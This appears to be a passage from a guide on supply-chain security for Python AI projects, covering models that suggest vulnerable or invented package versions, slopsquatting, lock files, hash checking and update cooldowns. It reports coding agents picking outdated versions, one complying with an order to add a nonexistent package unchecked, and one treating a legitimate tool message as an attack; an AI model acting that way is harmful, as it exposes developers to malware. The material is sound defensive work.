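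Liu and colleagues counted a version range in a file as vulnerable if it allowed any vulnerable release. A new installation would normally take the latest release, so their count overstates the risk to new users. But it leaves out transitive dependencies, because it covers only packages named in the files.

Of the exact versions, 19.8% had a known flaw, and this figure avoids the first problem. The requirements file for StarCoder, a model that writes code, listed transformers 4.28.1 and tqdm 4.65.0, both vulnerable. Anyone who installs from that file will get the flawed versions until somebody edits it.

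Half of the flaws stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the release of the first affected version. Liu and colleagues compare this with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general, and suggest that packages for language models receive less scrutiny. That comparison deserves little weight because TensorFlow, Django and Ansible supplied 71% of the flaws. The median may largely reflect those three packages, and the last two have little to do with language models. Still, with delays this long, a clean scan does not rule out flaws that will become public in a few years.

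Only nine of the 52 repositories (17.3%) had merged a pull request that dealt with a vulnerability. Of the 100 such requests, 79 updated a dependency. Half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, but one took 502 days. Liu and colleagues found these requests by searching for words such as "security" and "CVE", so they would have missed routine updates that happened to remove a flaw. Even so, a team should scan a model repository's requirements file before using it and expect to change some of the versions.

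### Versions that language models suggest

Developers also get package versions from AI models. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow, asking for versions either in a requirements file or in a comment beside each import. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 6% of the libraries when asked for a requirements file and 95% when asked for comments.

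With comments, 36.70% to 55.70% of the tasks, depending on the model, included at least one library version with a known flaw. For each model, 72% to 91% of these flaws were public before its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

The models mostly suggested versions that were popular some time ago. The median version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff, probably because older versions appear in far more documentation and example code. Across all ten models, 75% of the versions given for the web library `requests` were 2.31.0, so switching models is unlikely to help much.

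About 11% of the library uses in the comment condition had a version that PyPI does not offer. For example, several models gave version 4.8.0 for `opencv-python`, whose real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.76. These mistakes are easy to notice because the installation fails, whereas a vulnerable version usually installs without warning.

The 36.70% to 55.70% range probably overstates how often the models themselves chose badly. Wang and colleagues used only libraries with at least one recorded flaw. If a model gave no version, they filled in the latest release as of February 2026 and counted any flaws in that release too. This rule probably explains why Django 6.0.1 was the most common vulnerable version, with 400 appearances. Django 6.0 was released in December 2025, after the cutoff of nine of the ten models.

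Wang and colleagues then tested two simple remedies: telling the model to avoid versions with known flaws, and supplying a vetted version of each library, normally the latest release without a recorded flaw. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version for four of the models.

| Model | Original request | Told to avoid known flaws | Given vetted versions |
|---|---|---|---|
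| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The instruction never lowered the share by more than 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose. A model working from memory can't reliably connect a version number with its recorded flaws, so asking it to be careful does little. Supplying vetted versions worked much better, but some exposure remained because every release of 8.67% of the libraries had a recorded flaw, and the models also added libraries that were not on the list.

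It is easier to start with a version that has no known flaws than to replace a bad one once the code depends on it. Of the 1,289 vulnerable library versions that Wang and colleagues found, only 63 had a release without any known flaw in the same major version (the first part of the version number). The others either had no clean release or required a move to a new major version, which often changes how a library works.

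### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can put common programming questions to a model, collect the invented names, and register malicious packages under them. A developer who later gets the same suggestion and installs the package will run the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

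The standard measurement of how often models mention nonexistent packages comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models, then checked the names against PyPI and npm in November. The rates were between 3.6% and 5.0%, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. Every model mentioned nonexistent packages more often for Python (4.4% to 6.0%) than for JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%).

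All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for Python, so one malicious package under such a name could reach users of several AI companies. Few of the invented names seem to have been registered so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had appeared on PyPI or npm about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the package indexes removed it.

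Small models that run on a developer's own computer may do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a checking program flagged 179 of 823 suggested packages (21.7%). About half of those, or roughly 11% of all suggestions, had invented names that were missing from PyPI. The others existed but had suspicious metadata, and some had names very similar to those of well-known projects.

One of these was `skimage`, the name used to import the image library scikit-image, which is called `scikit-image` on PyPI. A developer who guesses the package name from the import may install something else, even though the model's code was correct. In earlier results, Churilov counted correct imports like this as invented packages, and removing them was the largest of the corrections that lowered the rates by about a fifth.

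Checking that a package exists on PyPI is not enough, because an attacker may have published it. Developers should copy the installation name from the project's own documentation. A package deserves suspicion if it first appeared recently, has a single release and links to no source repository, especially if a model recommended it as a standard tool.

### Coding agents that can query an index

Churilov, and Wang and colleagues, tested models that answered from memory. A coding agent can look up a package or use an installer that does so, which should prevent many of the errors. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested two agents on 60 tasks in six package ecosystems, three times each. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The prompts asked for a feature without mentioning any package.

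The agents still wrote outdated versions in 29% of the valid runs with Opus and 39% with DeepSeek. None of these were in Python projects, where the agents mostly used `uv add`, a command that finds the newest release and records it. They did worst with GitHub Actions, which has no such command, and wrote outdated versions in every run. For example, they requested version 4 of GitHub's `checkout` action when the latest was 7.0.1. An AI project with up-to-date Python packages can therefore still have old components in its build pipeline.

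Access to a package index did not always help. DeepSeek twice used a Java package search service with out-of-date data. In another run, it found the newest release of a database connector but chose a much older one "for predictability". Choosing an older release was sometimes sensible, such as when the newest one would not run on the installed version of the programming language.

These figures count outdated versions, not all of which are vulnerable. Singla and colleagues measured how often agents introduce known flaws, using pull requests from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Agents chose a version with an already public flaw in 924 of 37,574 additions and updates (2.46%), compared with 659 of 40,110 (1.64%) for humans. A patched version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents and humans may have been working on different tasks, so the gap does not prove that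 agents are worse at choosing safe versions.

Both rates are far below those of Wang and colleagues, who found known flaws in 33% to 46% of library versions in the comment condition. However, their study included only libraries with recorded flaws, and the models had no existing project to work from. The 2.46% rate is probably a better guide to what agents do in practice, although agents have changed since those pull requests. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a dependency, and 75.0% of those specified a version.

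It is less clear how often agents with index access invent package names. Churilov excluded such agents, noting that lookups could eliminate the problem. Sharma and colleagues did not measure a rate either, but in one test they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, and it complied.

Their own tool, YUL, blocked the change. It checks each dependency against the package index before the agent's edit reaches the project file, and rejects nonexistent packages and outdated versions. It also tells the agent which version to use. With this check, Opus ended up with the newest release in 39 of 42 outdated runs, and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. In some runs, DeepSeek treated the tool's message as a possible attack because it mentioned versions newer than the model's training data.

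YUL would not stop slopsquatting once an attacker has registered the name, since the package then exists. Its preference for the newest release is also risky. During the LiteLLM attack in March, an agent that followed this rule would have chosen the malicious version, as would one that ran `uv add` without further restrictions. A safer check would use the same mechanism to accept only versions that have no known flaws and have been public for a minimum number of days. It should also require a person to approve any package name new to the project.

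## Locking versions and file hashes

An installer that takes the newest acceptable release chooses versions again on every machine. A lock file lets a team settle the versions once and review them. A tool works out every package the project needs, direct and transitive, and records the exact versions and file hashes in the lock file. Later installations use those versions and hashes and ignore anything published since.

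### From version ranges to a lock file

Riddell, in *Tool-Agnostic Python Lock Files With PEP 751 and pylock.toml*, starts from a requirements file with two names: `pandas`, for tables of data, and `scipy`, for scientific computing. The command `pip lock` then searches for a consistent set of versions:

1. pip takes the newest pandas, 3.0.2, which requires `numpy` (a library for numerical arrays) from 2.3.3 and `python-dateutil` from 2.8.2.
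2. It takes the newest SciPy, 1.17.1, which also requires NumPy.
3. pip picks the newest NumPy that both packages accept, 2.4.4.
4. `python-dateutil` requires `six`, which brings the set to five packages.

If SciPy had excluded NumPy 2.3.3 and later, pip would have had to backtrack to an older pandas or SciPy. Sometimes no compatible set of versions exists. *Lock file*, a documentation page for the Python package manager PDM, gives the example of a project that requires Django 3.1.4 and a version of `asgiref` below 3. Django 3.1.4 needs `asgiref` 3.2.10 or later, so PDM stops and prints both conditions. The developer can choose an older Django or drop the limit on `asgiref`. PDM also allows an override, but the project then runs a combination that violates one of its own requirements.

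A resolver uses only the version ranges that packages declare, and those can be wrong. Flask 2.0.0, a web framework, allows any version of Werkzeug from 2.0 onward, but it does not work with Werkzeug 3.0.0, which came out two years later. A team should run its tests on a newly locked set of versions before adopting it.

Once pip has a set, it writes the lock file. This is the NumPy entry from Riddell's example, without the download address and with the file name shortened:

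```toml
[[packages]]
name = "numpy"
version = "2.4.4"

[[packages.wheels]]
name = "numpy-2.4.4-cp314-cp314-manylinux_..._x86_64.whl"

[packages.wheels.hashes]
sha256 = "27a8d92cd10f1382a67d7cf4db7ce18341b66438bdd9f691d7b0e48d104c2a9d"
```

The file name identifies a wheel for Python 3.14 on Linux with an Intel or AMD processor. The SHA-256 algorithm produced the hash. pandas and SciPy share this entry.

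The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* describes how an installer uses a lock file. The installer first checks that the file covers the machine's Python version and operating system. It then selects the packages that apply to the machine, chooses a wheel for each by file name, downloads it, and stops the installation if the wheel's size or hash differs from the record. It does not run a resolver, and it must choose from the names in the lock file regardless of what the index offers. An entry may also list the package's dependencies for people auditing the file, but installers must ignore that list.

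The specification's example lock file covers Python 3.12 on Windows and Linux. It lists two wheels for NumPy 2.2.3, a 12.6 MB one for Windows and a 16.1 MB one for Linux. On a Mac, the installer must stop with an error because the file doesn't cover macOS or include a wheel for it.

### What each kind of file records

Python projects use several kinds of file to describe their packages, and some that look like lock files are not.

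| File | Exact versions | Transitive packages | File hashes | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requirements list | Only if the author adds them | Usually missing | No | Any, with a new search each time |
| Output of `pip freeze` | Yes | Yes | No | The machine that produced it |
| Hashed requirements file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually one |
| `uv.lock` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Several |
| `pylock.toml` | Yes | Yes | Yes | One or several, depending on the tool |

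`pip freeze` prints the packages in the current environment with their versions. PyPI advises against treating the output as a lock file because it has no hashes. One version number can cover several files. For example, Riddell's cross-platform lock lists eleven wheels and a source distribution for NumPy 2.4.4. Someone who controlled a company's package mirror could send a different file under the same version, and with no hash to check, pip would accept it.

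The `pip-compile` command from pip-tools, an add-on to pip, can produce a requirements file with hashes. If the file contains even one hash, pip applies its strict mode to the whole installation. According to the pip documentation, every package must then have an exact version and a hash, and a dependency missing from the file causes an error. These rules exist because an attacker could get in through a single unprotected package. pip also rejects MD5 and SHA-1 hashes as too weak.

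Version 26.2 of pip added the `--no-require-hashes` option, which checks only the packages that have hashes. It helps teams that combine published packages with local folders or Git repositories, but it allows packages without hashes to be installed unchecked, which the strict rule prevents. The opposite option, `--require-hashes`, belongs in deployment scripts because it makes pip reject a requirements file that has no hashes.

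uv, a package manager from the company Astral, writes its own `uv.lock`. Only uv installs from this format directly, but Astral's *Locking and syncing* describes exports to a hashed requirements file, to `pylock.toml`, and to CycloneDX, an SBOM format.

`pylock.toml` is the standard format for Python lock files. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed it because at least five tools had their own ways of recording versions, and every scanner or hosting service had to decide which to support. The proposal passed on 31 March 2025. Each wheel or source distribution in the file needs at least one hash. An entry for a Git repository has an exact commit identifier instead. An entry for a local folder has neither, so the folder's contents can change without the lock file changing.

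### Support for the standard format

pip can write and read `pylock.toml`, but both features are experimental. The writing command arrived in version 25.1, and Stéphane, in *Announcement*, introduced the reading side with version 26.1, warning that it could change or disappear. pip does not yet handle extras (optional sets of dependencies that a user can request) when it installs from such a file. It checks hashes but not file sizes, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install from a pylock.toml lockfile with pip*, which matters little because a file of a different size would also have a different hash.

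uv exports the format as a stable feature and installs from it as a preview, while `uv.lock` remains its main format. PDM can use `pylock.toml` in place of its own file and plans to make it the default. Its documentation still calls this experimental, although *Help me shake out pip-lock*, a 2026 forum post that compares the tools, lists PDM's support as stable. Poetry, another package manager, exports the format through a plugin from version 2.3 but cannot yet use it in place of `poetry.lock`.

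Hatch's *How to use lockfiles* describes how Hatch uses pip or uv to generate a separate `pylock` file for each of a project's environments. Pipenv's *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support* explains that Pipenv gives `pylock.toml` priority over its own `Pipfile.lock` if a project has both. An old exported `pylock.toml` left in the repository could therefore override a newer `Pipfile.lock`.

For now, most teams are better off keeping their own tool's lock file as the master copy and exporting `pylock.toml` for services that need it. They have to repeat the export whenever the master changes.

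### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash shows that a file is the one the team locked, not that the file was safe. A team that locked LiteLLM while the March release was available would have recorded the malware's hash, and every later check would have passed. Removing the release from PyPI would block new downloads from there, but a company mirror could keep supplying its saved copy.

Hash checking also depends on where the first hash came from. uv normally records the hash provided by the package index. pip can print the hashes of files it has just downloaded, which its documentation suggests as a convenient way to start a list. In either case, if the download is tampered with or the index is compromised at that moment, the lock file will contain the wrong file's hash, and later checks will accept that file.

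Anyone who can edit the lock file can change its hashes too, so a change to it needs the same review as a change to code. This review is tedious because lock files can be long. Willison (2026) ran `pip lock` on two packages, the data publishing tool Datasette and the language-model tool LLM, and got a 519-line file. A reviewer can save time by looking for unfamiliar package names and download addresses on unexpected servers. The format also has a field for the upload time, which would show whether a release was only minutes old.

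uv has a preview feature that compares the locked packages with OSV's list of known malware and stops the installation if one matches. It can help with a lock made during an attack, but only after somebody has reported the release.

### Installations that bypass the lock

A lock file protects only what the installer takes from it, which leaves an easily missed gap for source distributions. The recorded hash covers the source archive, but pip must also fetch the tools that build it, and it normally chooses their versions during installation. A malicious release of a build tool could therefore run even if every recorded hash matched.

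Some teams restricted their build tools with a constraints file, a list of permitted versions that pip applies to whatever it installs. PyPA, which maintains pip, states in its *Announcement* (2026) that from pip 26.2 these files no longer affect the separate environments in which pip builds packages. Teams that relied on this must now use the `--build-constraint` option to keep their build tools restricted. Poetry 2.3 also added build constraints.

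pip can also keep a wheel that it built earlier and use it again. It then checks the recorded hash against the original source archive, so the check doesn't cover the wheel itself or the tools that made it. The simplest protection is to refuse source distributions with `--only-binary :all:`. The 2023 article *Use “pip install” safely* combines this option with `--require-hashes` and `--no-deps`, which stops pip from adding any package that the file does not list.

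Notebooks often begin with a cell that runs `pip install`, and some scripts install missing packages when they start. Both fetch the newest versions without updating the lock file. Adding those packages to the project's requirements and locking them fixes this. Blocking access to package indexes on production machines also helps, because unplanned installations then fail visibly.

Plugins cause a similar problem. LLM installs them with its own command, which ignores the project's lock file. Other programs, such as the testing tool pytest, load any plugin they find in the environment, so a package left over from an earlier experiment can still run. According to Astral's documentation, `uv sync` removes packages that are absent from the lock file, while `uv run` and `uv pip install` leave them in place. `pdm sync` removes them only with the `--clean` option, and pip has no equivalent command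 yet.

Build pipelines need locking too, because attackers can move the tags that steps refer to, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's tags. PyPI recommends referring to steps by commit hash and keeping a lock file for the Python packages that the pipeline uses. For packages from Git, the `pylock.toml` specification likewise requires installers to fetch the recorded commit rather than the tag or branch the developer originally requested.

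### Separate builds for each GPU platform

PyTorch publishes a different build for each kind of accelerator, and Python packaging has no standard way to request one. Astral's *Using uv with PyTorch* explains that PyTorch works around this by putting each kind of build on its own index and adding a suffix to the version, such as 2.11.0+cpu for CPUs or 2.11.0+cu130 for CUDA 13.0. Installing version 2.11.0 from PyPI gives the CUDA 13.0 build on Linux but a CPU-only build on Windows or macOS.

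The same requirements can produce different software on a laptop and on a server. According to Debian's *pip3 lock* manual page, the lock file that pip generates is guaranteed to be valid only for the Python version and platform that produced it. A developer who runs `pip lock` on a Mac can't rely on that file on a Linux GPU server and has to run the command again there.

uv can put both in one lock file. The project lists several indexes for `torch`, each with a condition, such as the CUDA index on Linux and the CPU index elsewhere. If the choice depends on the user, the project can define two extras, `cpu` and `cu130`, and declare that they conflict. uv then works out a set of versions for each, and installation fails if somebody requests both, as Astral notes in its settings reference.

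A project can easily leave a package out of this arrangement. `torchvision`, PyTorch's image library, also has separate GPU builds. If the project ties only `torch` to the CUDA index, `torchvision` will come from PyPI, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Install PyTorch with uv*. Builds for AMD and Intel GPUs also need versions of Triton, the compiler package that an attacker impersonated in 2022. Although `torch` would bring these in anyway, Astral advises listing them among the project's own dependencies and tying them to the PyTorch index.

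uv can also detect the GPU driver and choose the build itself, with `--torch-backend=auto`. This is handy on a personal machine, but two machines with different drivers will get different builds. A lock should name the build explicitly.

Exports to the standard format are less flexible. According to *Help me shake out pip-lock*, `uv export` will not export two conflicting sets of dependencies together, so a project with CPU and GPU versions needs a file for each. The post proposes a new pip-tools command that would write both sets into one file under separate conditions, but acknowledges that one file per version is easier to audit. A team that deploys to a single kind of GPU server has little reason to use a combined file.

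Large compiled packages also cause practical problems. An installer can't complete a hash check until it has the whole file, so it has to download all of a damaged PyTorch wheel before it can report the error. Publishers also tend to skip less common platforms. PDM warns that a lock meant for every platform can be wrong when a release lacks some of the wheels, and suggests locking for the platforms in use. None of these files cover GPU drivers or system libraries.

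### Tying a package to one index

A project that uses PyTorch's index or a company's private one has to control which index supplies each package. Otherwise, it may install a package that somebody else has published on PyPI under the same name, as happened with `torchtriton`. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, uv by default searches the indexes in order, with PyPI last, and considers only the versions on the first index that has the package. pip compares versions across all the indexes, so it can install a stranger's package with a higher version number. uv also offers this behaviour as the `unsafe-best-match` option.

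The default protects a private name only while the private index has it. If a colleague deletes the package or mistypes its name, uv moves on to PyPI. Tying the package to an index prevents this:

```toml
[[tool.uv.index]]
name = "pytorch"
url = "<address of the PyTorch index>"
explicit = true

[tool.uv.sources]
torch = { index = "pytorch" }
```

The last line makes uv take `torch` only from this index. The `explicit` setting stops uv from using the index for any package the project hasn't tied to it, so ordinary packages still come from PyPI. A project can tie packages only to indexes defined in its own file, so a developer's personal settings cannot redirect `torch`.

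Login problems can undermine the arrangement. If a private index rejects the user's credentials, uv stops searching, which is the safe response. It makes an exception for the PyTorch index, which returns the same "forbidden" error when it lacks a package. If a team configures uv to ignore that error on its private index too, a failed login could send uv to PyPI. GitLab and some other services forward anonymous requests to PyPI, and uv tries an anonymous request first, so a private address could supply a public package. Setting `authenticate = "always"` for the private index makes uv log in before requesting anything.

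With pip, it is simpler to replace PyPI with a single company index that offers only approved packages. Hashes also help, because once the lock file has the hash of the genuine private package, a fake package with the same name and version fails the check. An attacker can then succeed only while somebody is creating or updating the lock file.

### Mismatches, missing files and silent changes

A hash mismatch stops the installation. The cause is often harmless, because a hash list built from pip's output covers only the file pip chose on one machine, and another machine may need a different wheel of the same version. In that case the developer should add the missing hash.

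A hash mismatch on a file with the same name is more serious. PyPI never lets anyone reuse a file name, so the cause must be the download, a mirror or cache, or an edit to the lock file. Other indexes may allow replacements, so the publisher may have rebuilt the package. Regenerating the lock file removes the error but records the unexplained file as correct. It is better to clear the cache, download the file again over another network, and compare the two copies. If they still differ from the lock file and the publisher can't explain why, the team should treat the mismatch as a possible attack.

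If the lock file lists no wheel that fits the machine, the installer normally builds the package from its source distribution, or stops if the lock file doesn't list one. Building is worse than stopping because it runs the publisher's code and may download build tools that aren't locked, and a slow installation may be the only sign that it happened. If the team sets the installer to refuse source distributions, the installation fails with an error instead, and the team can then lock again with that platform included. If no suitable wheel exists, the team can build one on a machine without credentials, using fixed versions of the build tools, then put it on its own package index and add its hash to the lock file.

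Automatic re-resolution is harder to notice because nothing fails. When a developer changes the requirements, `uv run` and `uv sync` update the lock file first. They keep existing versions that still meet the requirements, so the main risk comes from newly added packages, which uv locks at their newest release. New releases of packages already in the lock do not trigger an update. Hatch also rewrites its lock during `hatch run` if the dependencies have changed.

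Build pipelines should use a command that fails when the lock file doesn't match the project's requirements. In uv, the `--locked` option does this, while `--frozen` uses the lock file without checking it, so a newly added requirement may be missing. PDM's similarly named `--frozen-lockfile` is much weaker. It prevents PDM from writing the lock file, but PDM can still search for versions and install them. The strict command in PDM is `pdm install --check`. Since version 2.3, Poetry installs the recorded packages by default without resolving them again. When one of these checks fails, a developer should run the lock command locally and submit the changed file for review.

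## Deciding when to take an update

A lock file keeps a project on its recorded versions until somebody refreshes it, so the team has to decide how soon to accept new ones. Updating early risks installing malware, but waiting leaves known flaws in place. A dependency cooldown settles part of this decision by setting a minimum age for new releases.

### Update bots

Many teams leave routine updates to a bot such as Renovate or GitHub's Dependabot. The bot checks the package index on a schedule. When it finds a newer version, it edits the project's requirements or lock file and opens a pull request. The project's tests run on the change, and a developer merges it.

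Bots can update dependencies very quickly. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 56.2% of the schedules in Dependabot settings were daily. Other automated tools merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests.

A malicious update can do harm before anyone merges it. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes how a bot's pull request can start a pipeline job that runs the new, malicious code. If the project uses the `pull_request_target` trigger, the malware can read all the pipeline's secrets, and rejecting the update an hour later is too late to stop it.

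The wait therefore has to come before the pull request. Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited until a release is at least three days old before opening a pull request for it, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Pull requests that fix known flaws still open immediately.

Before that change, teams had to turn on the wait themselves, and few did. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 (about 9%) adopted a cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the general delays these projects set, 64.3% were seven days. Security linters, programs that check settings for unsafe choices, prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. According to Nesbitt, one of these linters, zizmor, by default flags any Dependabot wait shorter than seven days, which may explain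 why seven-day waits are so common.

One repository's Dependabot configuration set the cooldown with `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`. Dependabot ignored the unrecognised setting and delayed no updates, so it is worth testing that a new cooldown works.

### Setting a cooldown in uv and pip

A bot's cooldown does not stop a developer from installing a ten-minute-old release by hand, so the installer needs its own setting. In uv this is `exclude-newer`, which at first took only a fixed date and gained relative durations on 9 December 2025 (*pypi uv 0.9.17*, 2025). pip 26.0 introduced `--uploaded-prior-to` on 30 January 2026, which also took only a fixed date at first (ichard26, *whats new in pip 26.0*, 2026). Version 26.1 added durations in days, according to PyPA.

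A seven-day cooldown in a uv project's `pyproject.toml` looks like this:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "7 days"
exclude-newer-package = { our-tools = false }
```

The last line exempts `our-tools`, an internal package that the team publishes. The pip equivalent of the seven-day setting is `uploaded-prior-to = P7D`, under `[install]` in pip's configuration file.

Astral's *Resolution* explains that, with this setting, uv ignores files uploaded in the past seven days when it resolves dependencies. uv checks the upload time of each file, so a wheel added today to a year-old release counts as new. uv also writes the cutoff into `uv.lock` and moves it forward only when it resolves again, so the lock file does not change just because a day has passed.

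The setting is easy to test on a package with a recent release. When Willison set a four-day wait in pip, it installed an older version of his LLM package instead of the one he had published three days earlier, according to InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support*.

Cooldowns have several gaps:

- A setting in one project does not protect installations elsewhere on the machine. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, points out that a single `pip install litellm` outside the project would have been enough during the March attack. PyPI recommends setting the cooldown for the whole machine.
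- uv does not apply the cooldown to packages from Git. If an index does not publish upload times, uv treats its files as unavailable until the team exempts the index or package.
- pip began to apply the cooldown to installations from `pylock.toml` only in version 26.2, according to PyPA.
- For GitHub Actions, Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind a tag. Nesbitt notes that a release published yesterday from a 100-day-old commit would pass a seven-day cooldown. No cooldown covers a moved tag like Trivy's, because the pipeline never takes an update.

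Cooldowns can also make a project's dependencies impossible to resolve. Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data jobs, adopted a four-day cooldown on 27 March 2026, three days after the LiteLLM attack. It required `pyodps` 0.12.6 or later, but version 0.12.6 was less than four days old, so the project had to lower the requirement to 0.12.5.1 (Potiuk, 2026, *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution*). uv deliberately leaves the cooldown out of its error messages, so a developer in this position sees only that no suitable version exists.

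### Woodruff's ten attacks

The idea of waiting is older than the current attacks. Renovate added a similar setting in 2019 because npm publishers could withdraw a package within 72 hours, which broke projects that had already adopted it. The security argument for waiting became popular in November 2025, when the security engineer William Woodruff published a review of ten supply-chain attacks. Eight had exposure windows of less than a week, and a 14-day cooldown would have prevented all but one of the ten.

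insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, goes through the attacks by name. They include the Ultralytics compromise, a hijacked GitHub action called `tj-actions`, and the XZ Utils backdoor. Woodruff did not draw them at random. He was writing about what he called high-visibility, mass-impact attacks, and he described the ten as a "very small sample set". Even if they had been a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 50% to 94%. The list also contains only attacks that somebody discovered. A backdoor that is still hidden would lower the share, and nobody can say by how much.

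GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a larger review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, which found the same pattern. For example, attackers compromised the JavaScript packages axios, Solana web3.js and ua-parser-js, and the malicious versions disappeared within hours. This review is also biased towards attacks that people noticed.

In the 2026 machine-learning cases, too, every compromise with a measured window on PyPI lasted less than four hours, so a one-day cooldown would have prevented it. The `torchtriton` attack of 2022 is a better argument for a seven-day cooldown, because the fake package was available for up to five days and would have outlasted Dependabot's three-day default. But people who install nightly builds want software that is less than a day old, so many would probably have turned the cooldown off.

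The attack that a 14-day cooldown would not have stopped was on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used across Linux systems. The attacker spent two years earning the maintainer's trust, then added a backdoor that went unnoticed for about five weeks, until a user investigated why logins had become slower. In a more extreme example from InfoQ, a backdoor in WordPress plugins stayed dormant for eight months before it activated across 400,000 installations.

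A cooldown only helps if something exposes the malware before it ends. A scanner has to recognise the code or a victim has to notice what it does, and a well-hidden dormant backdoor avoids both. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Woodruff concedes that a malicious maintainer has unlimited time to carry out an attack. He guesses that there may be about ten compromised packages for every malicious maintainer, but offers no hard numbers. That ratio would explain why cooldowns can stop most attacks and still miss some of the worst.

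### The odds of catching a short attack

The protection a cooldown adds depends on how often the project already takes new versions. Suppose a malicious release is available for 152 minutes, as LiteLLM's was in March according to PyPI, and the resolver always takes the newest version. A project without a lock that installs every hour will fetch it two or three times.

Suppose the project has a lock file and refreshes it once a week at a random time. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the chance that the refresh falls inside the 152-minute window is 152 ÷ 10,080, or about 1.5%. The same calculation works for other refresh schedules.

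| How the project takes new versions | Chance of fetching the malicious release |
|---|---|
| Installs every hour without a lock | 100% |
| Refreshes its lock daily at a random time | 10.6% |
| Refreshes weekly, with both refresh and attack in the same 40 working hours | 6.3% |
| Refreshes weekly at a random time | 1.5% |
| Uses a seven-day cooldown | 0% if the index removes the release within the week |

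The 6.3% row is probably more realistic than the 1.5% row for many teams, because people update dependencies during the working day and both LiteLLM attacks happened on weekdays during European working hours.

Even without a cooldown, a weekly refresh removes most of the risk from a single short attack. However, the risk adds up across the hundreds of packages in a typical project. If ten of them suffered such an attack over the years, a 1.5% chance of installing the malicious release each time would mean about a 14% chance of installing at least one. Longer attacks are much more dangerous without a cooldown. A malicious release that stays available for three days has a 43% chance of getting into a weekly refresh, but a seven-day cooldown would block it.

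### If everyone waits

Paterson objects that cooldowns work by letting other people get hacked first. If everyone adopted a seven-day cooldown, nobody would install a release during its first week, and any malware in it might be discovered a week later.

Woodruff answers that security companies scan new packages automatically and compete to be the first to report an attack, so discovery does not depend on victims. He says scanners regularly find malware on PyPI, which then removes it. Reports from trusted researchers also triggered the quarantine of `telnyx`.

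The LiteLLM attacks support both sides. Security firms spotted the October release within six minutes, which suggests that they did not need victims to complain. In March, however, a user noticed the malware because of a bug in it, and 13 users reported the package to PyPI. Scanners might have caught it anyway, given several days. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* acknowledges that scanners such as the company's own GuardDog recognise only signs of malware that somebody has written a rule for.

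Attackers could also adapt by writing malware that does nothing for its first eight days, by which time most cooldowns have expired. insanitybit therefore argues that data from before cooldowns became common cannot show how well they will work afterwards. Woodruff accepts the point and describes his 80–90% as an observation about past attacks, adding that he would have considered even half that figure very good. He also thinks attackers would struggle to extend their windows, because malware in a popular package reaches many victims but is detected quickly, while malware in an obscure one stays unnoticed but reaches fewer people.

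Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the package index holds every release for a few days before anyone can install it. Scanners could inspect the waiting files, and maintainers would receive a notice of any release they had not made. Similarly, Debian, a Linux distribution, waits 2 to 10 days before moving a new package version from its "unstable" collection to "testing". A queue would protect people who never configure anything, including developers who carelessly run `pip install`. It would also need staff to approve urgent releases, and Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review.

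That would be a better arrangement for Python as a whole. But PyPI still makes new releases available immediately, and a single team does not make anyone safer by installing them on the first day on a machine that holds its credentials. A team that wants to help can test new releases early on a machine that holds no secrets.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

Cooldowns delay good releases as well as bad ones. In *21st November 2025*, Willison (2025) makes the main argument against them, that every hour of delay gives attackers another hour to exploit a flaw that the new version fixes. A published fix can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. AI models make this comparison faster, so a team should not assume it has a week before an attack.

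For many flaws, a cooldown does less harm than it first seems because, as Liu and colleagues found, maintainers usually fix a flaw before it becomes public. If the fixed version is already a week old on the day of disclosure, a project with a seven-day cooldown can install it at once. The delay does the most harm when the fix is released with the disclosure or after it.

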